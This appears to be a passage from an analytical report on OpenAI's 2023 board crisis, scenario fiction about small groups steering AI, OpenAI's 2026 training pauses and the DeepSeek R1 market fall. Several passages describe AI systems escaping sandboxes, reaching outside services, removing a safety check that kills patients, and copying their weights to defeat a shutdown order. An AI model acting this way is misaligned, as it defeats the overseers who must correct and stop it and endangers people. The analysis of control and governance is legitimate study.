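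Sutskever and Toner disagree about the proposed merger with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was and that Toner was the most supportive of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. After his deposition became public, Toner wrote in a post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, that she had not brought about the call and that he was wrong about the others' support. At the trial she described making Amodei chief executive as "an option worth considering", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. Palazzolo reported at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that the board had approached Amodei. Considering an option is weaker than supporting it, so the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

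The evidence also conflicts on whether the directors cared if OpenAI survived. Sutskever remembered executives warning that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus". Her explanation fits what the board did. The directors might have accepted the staff scattering, but moving almost all of them to a for-profit company outside the nonprofit's control would have defeated the purpose of dismissing Altman.

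*Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft, more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella said he never got a clear explanation from the directors and called their conduct "amateur city". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Altman denied the main accusation, testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings.

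The trial did not settle any of this, including whether Altman had misled his board. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. It therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders to breach the charity's trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

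### What the crisis changed

Altman's dismissal and its reversal each need to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. If the directors had never acted, Altman would have kept running OpenAI, as he did anyway, so the dismissal probably mainly changed the board and who left the company. If the dismissal had stood, OpenAI might have become a very different company or ceased to matter. Claims that the crisis changed everything usually rely on this second comparison, which measures the effect of Altman's return.

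The new board is the clearest direct result of the crisis. Two of the three independent directors left as a condition of the settlement, and Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates to succeed them and approving others. He testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor and Altman both stressed that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors, which is true but is weak evidence of who had the leverage. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, told the jury she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The board later regained some of that experience, and the AI researcher Zico Kolter now chairs its safety committee.

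The crisis settled the board's composition in Altman's favour, but the board would probably have changed before long anyway. It had three empty seats. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it, although he voted with her against Altman a few weeks later.

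The departures of safety staff are harder to tie to those five days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. But he had voted to dismiss the chief executive and could hardly have gone back to his old role, so the crisis probably hastened his departure. Jan Leike, who had led the team on controlling superhuman AI with him, left the same month and joined Anthropic. According to Fortune (2024), Leike complained that management had not given the team the resources it had promised, a dispute that could also have happened under the old board.

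OpenAI disbanded both Leike's team and Campbell's during 2024. Murati and two research leaders announced their departures that September, and she later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Her complaints about Altman dated from two years earlier. OpenAI had been losing people who disagreed with its leadership since long before anyone tried to dismiss Altman, including the founders of Anthropic, who had left by early 2021.

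The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against profit.

| | November 2023 | After the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Nonprofit board | Nonprofit board, with almost the same members as the company's board |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | $6.08 billion, plus any profits beyond all the caps | 26% of the shares, worth about $200 billion |
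| Microsoft's financial interest | Up to $92 billion, rising from 2025 | 27% of the shares |
| OpenAI's valuation | $86 billion | $852 billion (2026) |

Altman argued in court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI had already used that argument in 2019, and its need for computing power grew enormously after ChatGPT, so some restructuring was likely with or without the crisis. But the directors who left would probably have bargained harder over it, and might have refused. By September 2024 OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). It gave up that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did more than the new board to keep the nonprofit in charge.

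The roughly tenfold growth in OpenAI's value between the crisis and the trial is poor evidence that Altman's return was important, because investors were paying far more for every leading AI lab. Anthropic had no such crisis, and its valuation rose from about $4 billion in the spring of 2023 to $183 billion in September 2025.

Leike joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and two former OpenAI executives now ran competing start-ups. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. It also became less dependent on OpenAI. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection to build its own AI products. Nadella's alarm in November may have contributed to that decision, but Microsoft had put $13 billion into one supplier and had reason to look for alternatives anyway.

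The crisis also revealed an existing weakness. The nonprofit had legal control, but it depended on employees who could leave and on Microsoft's computers and money. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own. In *The Economist* that May, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had fallen short and that regulation was needed to protect the public interest, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024).

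### Three other endings

The dismissal could have held only if enough of the staff accepted it, and the board had made little effort to persuade them. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If Murati had told them on Friday that she shared the directors' concerns, and the directors had given examples, more people might have stayed. But Brockman and the three researchers left on the first day, and the dismissal put the employees' share sale at risk. The examples were also easy to challenge, since so many came from one person and nobody had checked them. The dismissal might have held with months of preparation. As the directors carried it out, it probably had less than an even chance on Friday and almost none by Monday.

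Even if the dismissal had lasted, it might not have slowed AI development much either. Shear supported selling OpenAI's products, and Google announced its Gemini models less than three weeks after the dismissal.

**The staff leave for Microsoft.** This was the most likely alternative by Monday. Microsoft had the legal papers, the computers and a budget of up to $29 billion, and almost every employee had signed the letter. But signing put pressure on the board without committing anyone to a new employer. Some signatories presumably wanted to protect their shares, which would have lost most of their value if everyone had left. Nadella also said he wanted to help the board keep its employees. If the directors had held out for another week, many researchers would probably have moved, and Microsoft would have owned one of the world's leading AI labs outright. The researchers would have lost some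 months but continued their work, with no nonprofit overseeing it.

**OpenAI merges with Anthropic.** A merger would have changed the industry most, because it would have put two of the leading labs under Amodei. But the testimony makes it the least plausible of the three outcomes. Sutskever opposed it, Anthropic raised obstacles, and the discussions barely went beyond a call. OpenAI's employees would also have had to accept a leader who had left the company after a power struggle. Sutskever's document described Amodei as having wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Most of the staff would still have had Microsoft's job offer, so a merger agreed that weekend might well have left Anthropic with OpenAI's models but few of the people who had built them.

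### The board crisis on the first four tests

No trend in AI development visibly changed in November 2023. OpenAI publishes too few figures to test formally for a change, but its share sale went ahead after Altman's return, and ChatGPT's audience kept growing. Microsoft's shares fell on the Friday and closed at a record high on the Monday.

The membership of OpenAI's board in 2024 depended heavily on the crisis. The terms of the restructuring and the founding of Safe Superintelligence depended on it moderately, and the general pace of AI depended on it little. Sam Altman's reinstatement mattered more than his dismissal, because OpenAI would probably have lost most of its staff if he had not returned.

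The consequences of the crisis depended more on a few people than ChatGPT's did. Those people were Altman, Murati, Nadella and four directors. If any one of the four directors had changed their mind on 16 November, Altman would not have been dismissed. But the directors could not control what followed, because the outcome also depended on hundreds of employees acting together.

The dismissal lasted five days, but none of the three directors who gave up their seats had returned to the board by the trial in May 2026. On this evidence, the crisis was a turning point in OpenAI's governance, but there is little sign that it changed the course of AI as a whole.

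## The board crisis compared with stories in which a few people redirect AI

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they could not make the dismissal last. Small groups in stories about AI are usually more successful. When the committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether to keep using a suspect model, the company obeys and nobody outside the committee overturns the vote. Comparing the board crisis with such stories shows what the stories leave out and whether the omission is justified.

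### The Omega Team

The prelude to *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, puts even fewer people in charge. In this story, also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, the chief executive of a technology company hand-picks a secret research group called the Omega Team. One Friday morning, while their families think they are on a company retreat, the team starts up Prometheus, an AI that is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. Prometheus finishes redesigning itself for the first time within an hour.

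Prometheus soon earns $1 million a day on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, so the team never has to ask the company's finance chief for money. The team then starts an animation business, which after three months takes in more than $100 million a day. Over the next few years the Omegas buy news channels, groom election candidates and run a charitable alliance that gradually takes over the work of governments, and by the end they control the planet.

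Many people work for the Omegas without knowing it. Scientists receive research reports that supposedly come from colleagues at another site, and the engineers who run the data centres think they are selling ordinary cloud computing. These workers can't take the work elsewhere because they don't know what it is. The only check on the plan comes from a security specialist on the team, who talks the others out of selling computer games because Prometheus might escape through them.

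### Who could decide and who could refuse

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenBrain's committee | The Omega Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds formal power? | Four of six directors | Ten officials and company leaders | The chief executive |
| Who can in fact stop the work? | The staff, and Microsoft, which supplied the computers | The committee, for a month or two | The team, while Prometheus stays offline |
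| What do the deciders know? | Mostly second-hand complaints about Altman | Circumstantial evidence against the model | The whole plan, but not how the AI's goals will develop |
| Can staff and investors leave? | Yes, and Microsoft offered to hire everyone | Staff can, but AI does most of the research | Hired staff can, but know nothing; there are no outside investors |
| Do rivals carry on? | Yes | Yes, with China two months behind | No rival knows of the project |
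| Can the decision be undone? | Yes, within five days | Only until the next AI has gained enough power | Only early on |

The people with the most to lose had a vote in the AI Futures Project's scenario but not at OpenAI. In its summary of the branch point, the AI Futures Project notes that the company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Because they vote, the 6–4 result already reflects much of the opposition. At OpenAI, neither Microsoft nor the employees with shares to sell could vote, and the directors learned how strongly they objected only after acting.

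*AI 2027* also contains a smaller episode like the November 2023 board crisis. Shortly before the vote, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense protests from employees. AI is doing nearly all of the company's research by then, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors evidently thought that staff would still have some power over who ran the company, even if they had little over what it built.

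### The staff as a veto

The November 2023 board crisis seems to count against all stories in which a few people redirect AI. A board or committee needs researchers, computers and money to train models, and the people who provide them may prefer a different direction. Once almost all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to continue the same work at Microsoft, the directors' legal control gave them very little power. On this view, a small group can only choose among directions that its staff and suppliers will accept, so an author who has ten people redirect AI has to explain why everyone else goes along with it.

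This is one case, though, and a better-prepared board with a less popular chief executive might have kept its staff.

Employees could also use the same power to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers did not threaten to resign, but if many researchers at one lab refused to work on a particular model, the lab's managers would have much the same problem as OpenAI's directors had.

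A defender of the scenarios can reply that the veto depended on conditions the stories deliberately remove. OpenAI needed its researchers because few other people could do the work. They all learned of the dismissal on the same afternoon, so they could organise over a weekend. Microsoft was also willing to hire them. A walkout would achieve little if AI did the research, the project were secret and the rivals had closed.

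### Does automation remove the veto?

The scenario's figures suggest that automation weakens the veto more slowly than this reply implies. In May 2027, OpenBrain dismisses or sidelines some staff who are foreign or sympathetic to AI safety, and *AI 2027* calls losing them "only somewhat costly". But in June, removing all the human researchers would still halve the pace of research, from a year of algorithmic progress per month to about six months.

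A complete walkout in August might have erased OpenBrain's entire speed advantage over the Chinese company DeepCent, which is moving at half its pace. By the October vote, the threat of a walkout would be weaker, because Agent-4 is much better than Agent-3 at research and the humans can barely follow what it does.

The committee members who want to continue also need the staff less, because they can rely on Agent-4. Those who want to slow down no longer trust Agent-4, so they need people to check its work. In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in enough outside researchers to quintuple its expertise in alignment, the work of giving AI the intended goals, and hundreds more join later. Automation therefore makes it easier to ignore employees who object to racing, while those who object to slowing down keep much of their power.

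Real labs had not reached that point by December 2026. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that AI was already speeding up OpenAI's research. But an engineer who gets twice as much done with AI is more valuable to an employer, as long as the AI can't do the work without the engineer. That would change with an automated coder, which could arrive in 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right about the pace. Even then, the lab would probably need people to decide which research to pursue.

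### Secrecy and rivals

Secrecy is a much weaker part of the reply. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's security is strict, and by August 2027 the government is wiretapping its employees. But its staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of its research secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The committee meets only because someone leaked the safety team's memo. Even in the slowdown ending, the members give both main political parties equal access to the AI partly because they fear another whistleblower.

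The Omegas, by contrast, keep their secret for years while taking over much of the world economy. Tegmark compares their motives with those of the physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but that project had Soviet spies in it. A few friends could plausibly keep a secret over a weekend, but the rest of the story needs lawyers, data centres and a disinformation campaign, any of which could expose the team.

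AI can also expose a project by misbehaving. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models broke out of an internal test of their hacking abilities in 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret once a second company was involved.

A few people trying to redirect AI would find it harder to stop rivals from interfering without a government's help. At the time of the vote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers could still join other American labs. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the five leading rivals' AGI projects in November and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for concessions that include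 a place in the project. An employee who disagreed with the committee would then have no comparable American employer to go to. OpenAI's nonprofit board never had such power over Microsoft.

The board crisis is good evidence against stories in which a small group redirects AI under roughly the conditions of 2023 to 2026. It is much weaker evidence that a government-backed committee would fail to redirect AI in a world where AI does most of the research. It also gives no reason to think such a committee would choose well.

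### Several labs a month apart

The AI Futures Project replaced the single leader with three close competitors in its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* OpenBrain starts 2027 one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and competition pushes all three to release models early. When a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update some software, the model removes a safety check although it is aware of the risk of overdoses, and four intensive care patients die. The deaths and rising unemployment draw the attention of the public and Congress months before anyone leaks a memo about Agent-4.

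The President then has OpenBrain's and Elaris's models test each other for a week. The results are ambiguous, but the experts think Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Having several labs makes this decision easier in one respect than in *AI 2027*, where a vote to stop leaves the United States without its best model. Here Elaris has another strong model, and the government gives Elaris most of OpenBrain's computing power, so the government can stop one lab without giving up the race.

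But the shutdown fails, because Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it sends out more copies before DeepCent freezes its copy. It then publishes its weights online, and more than a dozen governments start to use it. In his comments for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo says that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the original slowdown ending, which he now considers a flaw.

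OpenAI's staff could defeat the board because they could take their knowledge to Microsoft. Agent-4 similarly defeats the President because it can move to other computers. In both cases, those with formal power give an order, but whoever does the work can continue it elsewhere. If the story is realistic, automation will not give small committees the control that OpenAI's directors lacked, because the AIs doing the work could leave as the staff could.

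The rest of the scenario is less convincing as a forecast. Within weeks of the leak, an Iranian drone swarm attacks a data centre and the great powers agree to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Kokotajlo calls this pattern "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The scenario's lead writer acknowledges being more hopeful about alignment than the rest of the team, and the plot depends on that optimism because Elaris's model turns out to be trustworthy.

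### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Halting work means stopping it for a time. Redirecting it means getting people to build something else, or to build the same thing differently. The slowdown in *AI 2027* involves both, because OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and then builds a more transparent model, Safer-1. The change of direction greatly reduces OpenBrain's research speed, since Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 can speed it up barely 20-fold.

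In 2026 a few people at OpenAI twice halted work on its strongest models. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The new security measures caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

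The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

This pause held for its full eleven days, while Altman's dismissal was reversed after five. The people who ordered the pause were running the company and could point to a specific incident. They also planned to restart, so employees had no reason to fear for their jobs or shares, and there is no sign that anyone tried to take the work elsewhere. The pause therefore shows that a lab's leaders can briefly stop their own work, but not that a board could stop it against their wishes or that the leaders could stop it for a year.

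Competitors did not have to pause too. During the August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI could probably withstand a delay of a few weeks, but a long pause by one company would mostly have changed which company was ahead.

The pauses changed how OpenAI trains its models more than what it builds. By November it was running frontier training without live internet access and could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Three days before the September pause ended, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for developers to write a structured argument about the risks before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also announced, in *Our first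 phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

OpenAI also let employees far below the board halt work. Under rules introduced in August, a serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run, as Fortune (2026) reported. A few employees on duty can now stop a run without a vote, though senior managers presumably decide when it restarts.

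These are lasting changes, but they did not change OpenAI's direction. It announced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after it resumed training. The board crisis had changed who governed OpenAI but not how it trained its models.

### Calls for a common pace

OpenAI's leaders also began to argue that no lab could slow down enough by itself. In a September essay quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously. That month Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. In a policy statement, OpenAI promised to work for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop".

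On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a lab holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. They did not specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would pass the check.

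Four men who run leading labs have far more formal power than OpenAI's independent directors had. If even they say they need one another's agreement, a story in which one company's committee redirects the whole field is incomplete. Yet the group that would have to agree is still very small. A deal among a few American labs could change the pace of AI considerably, at least until Chinese labs caught up. Employees of the American labs would also find it harder to escape the limits by changing jobs.

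The AI Futures Project has moved in a similar direction. Its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The plan still depends on a deal between the major powers, but it tries to prevent a single committee from having control.

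By early December 2026 the calls had produced proposals but no binding limit. The labs had not agreed on how to measure progress. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that developers could easily game perplexity and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

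## DeepSeek R1 and the stock market fall of January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. Unlike the OpenAI board crisis, which four directors started, the market fall came from thousands of investors changing their minds at about the same time.

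### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, whose hedge fund had been buying Nvidia chips since 2021, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model with 671 billion parameters. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it cheaper to train and run.

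DeepSeek then made R1 from V3. The company gave the model problems with known answers and adjusted its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI had offered a reasoning model, o1, since September 2024, but it hid the model's reasoning and kept the weights private. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to users and published the weights on 20 January 2025.

R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics. It scored 79.8% on a 2024 American school competition, against 79.2% for o1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on one test of practical programming (53.3% against 61.7%). But R1 was much cheaper, at $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

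The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3 only. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total hours its H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. It later published figures for R1 calculated the same way.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
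| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing training data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and test runs, and the R1 figures leave out experiments on a smaller model. None of these figures covers salaries or the purchase of chips, and Mok puts the price of DeepSeek's 10,000 older A100 chips alone at close to $80 million. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, explains why such omissions matter. Its developers had to run several reinforcement learning experiments to find good settings for each model, and they tested the model repeatedly between stages.

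The figure for the final run is credible, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicted about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took roughly 30 million, so DeepSeek had trained a competitive model with about a tenth of the computing time. Many people compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions American companies were spending on data centres, but data centres also run models for customers and last for many training runs.

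### Who lost money on 27 January

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared closing prices on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January. Nvidia fell 17.0%, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.5%. Taboga does not treat these falls as measures of R1's effect, partly because many companies were reporting earnings at the time. R1's effect could also have been larger than the falls if good news about something else offset part of it.

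The market's general fall cannot explain Nvidia's. If Nvidia's shares usually moved twice as much as the market, they would have lost about 3%. Most stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, 351 in all, according to the Milwaukee Independent. Apple gained 3.3% and Meta 1.9% (Hansen and Alpert, *AI Stock Rout*, 2025). The heavy losses were among companies that depended on data-centre construction. Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 29.9%, and the power producer Vistra fell 28.3% (Dawn, *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value*, 2025).

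Companies that were likely to use cheap AI also gained. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, sorted American companies by whether their executives had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. From 21 to 28 January, those that had discussed it gained 1.2% relative to the others, after adjustment for general market movements. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%, much less than Nvidia lost on the Monday, partly because Zhao's period includes a rally the week before and a rebound the day after.

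### Why the fall came a week late

American markets were closed on 20 January, but investors could have sold on the 21st. Instead, AI stocks rose sharply on 22 January after President Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. V3's training cost had been public since December.

Much of the information seems to have reached investors over the following weekend. On Saturday, the technology investor Jeffrey Emanuel published an analysis suggesting that DeepSeek's models may have cost 45 times less to train than leading American ones, according to Utility Dive. On Sunday, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Few fund managers read technical reports, but any of them could try the app. Zhao found that Google searches for DeepSeek climbed all week and peaked on 28 January.

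Because of the delay, an event study of the first two trading days after the release would have missed the fall. Taboga chose the later dates because market commentators had linked the fall to DeepSeek. This is reasonable, but a window chosen to include a known crash will always show a large negative return, so the size of the return alone is not evidence that R1 caused the fall.

### Did traders know about tariffs?

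Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, proposed a different cause in Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. He suggested that someone had tipped off traders about Trump's plans for tariffs on foreign-made chips, which Trump announced later that Monday. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Lee found it odd that investors would take a week to react to R1, or would sell Nvidia shares because a Chinese company had succeeded with Nvidia's chips. He also pointed out that the shares did not fall again after the announcement, possibly because prices already reflected it. He acknowledged that he could not prove his theory.

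The timing makes a leak possible but not especially likely. Trump spoke in Florida on Monday afternoon, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump plans to impose up to 100% tariffs on foreign-made chips* (2025), but the selling began in Asia many hours earlier, so traders would have needed the tip by Sunday evening, American time. The news was also less surprising than Lee's theory requires, because Trump was repeating a campaign promise (De Vynck and Timsit, 2025).

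The pattern of gains and losses is better evidence against the theory. Mok lists Apple among the companies that tariffs on Taiwanese chips would severely harm, yet Apple's shares rose. Power producers don't sell chips, but their shares fell too, including in Canada, where TransAlta lost 20.6% and Capital Power 17%, according to Good (2025). Tariffs could have hurt them indirectly by making data centres more expensive, but this would not explain Apple's gain. A fear that AI would need fewer chips and less electricity explains both Apple's gain and the power producers' losses.

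Prices also recovered on Tuesday, after Trump had confirmed the supposed rumour. Nvidia gained about 9%, and CME Group reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 2.0%. Lee's theory is consistent with the fact that prices did not fall again, but is harder to reconcile with a rebound of this size.

Zhao's placebo test also counts slightly against the tariff explanation. She sorted companies by how often their executives had mentioned tariffs, rather than by how often they had mentioned AI, and found no significant difference in returns. But her sample left out Nvidia and other AI suppliers, so the test provides little evidence about the largest losses. Tariff rumours may have contributed to the fall, but DeepSeek is a much better explanation for most of it.

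### What happened to demand for chips

Nvidia's 9% gain on Tuesday recovered less than half of its loss, because the shares were rising from a lower price. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* reported that the Nasdaq 100 made up its losses within days and that Nvidia's shares had gained 60% since the crash. Investors also returned quickly to power companies. By that Thursday, Constellation Energy and Vistra were the two best-performing stocks in the S&P 500 for January, according to Sherwood News' *Despite DeepSeek, the AI energy trade is alive and well* (2025).

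Investors feared that demand for Nvidia's chips would collapse, and the company's sales are a better test of that fear than its share price. Its revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* concludes that R1 produced "no changes in investment trends". Demand did not collapse, although companies might have bought even more chips without R1.

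Lee had expected this, and so had several analysts on the day of the crash. When AI gets cheaper to run, each task needs fewer chips, but people may give AI many more tasks. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when more efficient use of a resource raises its total consumption.

Whether this happens depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists measure as an elasticity. An elasticity of 1 means a 1% cut in price raises use by about 1%. Suppose a new method cuts both the price of a token and the computing it requires by 90%. With an elasticity of 1, people use ten times as many tokens, and demand for chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.3, they use about twenty times as many, and chip demand doubles. With an elasticity of 0.7, they use five times as many, and chip demand halves.

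In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used daily price differences between companies that host the same model to estimate short-run elasticities just above 1. Some of this response presumably comes from customers switching from more expensive hosts, so total use probably responds less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely across the whole market.

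A trial in the summer of 2026 has a similar limitation. OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models, discounted two OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, by 50%. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use of a third model, Sol, stayed almost flat at full price, then jumped when it was discounted too. Developers clearly respond to prices, but some of the extra use may have shifted from other models or from direct purchases from OpenAI.

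Over several years, people also spend what they save from falling prices on better AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant, which suggests that customers kept moving to more capable models. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens per answer. Demand for chips might have risen nearly as much if AI prices had stayed the same, because the models improved so much and labs needed more computing power to train them. Taboga therefore goes too far in calling the growth in Nvidia's revenue the Jevons paradox in practice.

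### The spread of open-weight models

Businesses could now download a strong reasoning model and run it on their own computers, without sending confidential data to OpenAI or DeepSeek. In China, Zhao asked listed companies about DeepSeek on two websites where they answer investors' questions. Of the 925 that replied, 23.2% said they had deployed it and another 31.6% said they planned to. These percentages are probably too high for Chinese companies in general, because companies with nothing to report had less reason to reply, and some that did reply may have wanted to impress investors.

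Other Chinese labs soon released strong open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in July. OpenAI followed with its gpt-oss models in August. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 developers with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers specialised in open models.

Taboga used OpenRouter's data to compare the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with everything else on the site.

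| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four labs' share hardly changed in the year after R1's release. It then fell by 39 percentage points in six months, when developers had many more alternatives. Anyone comparing only January 2025 with July 2026 might credit R1 with a change that mostly happened a year later. Even as their share fell, use of the four labs' closed models kept growing, and rose almost fortyfold over the whole period.

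OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. It handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, according to Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu in *AI Premium*, and it attracts developers who want to switch easily between models. Some of the growth in its token count came from the platform's rising popularity. The remaining 77% of its tokens in July 2026 went to American open models and closed models from smaller companies as well as to Chinese models.

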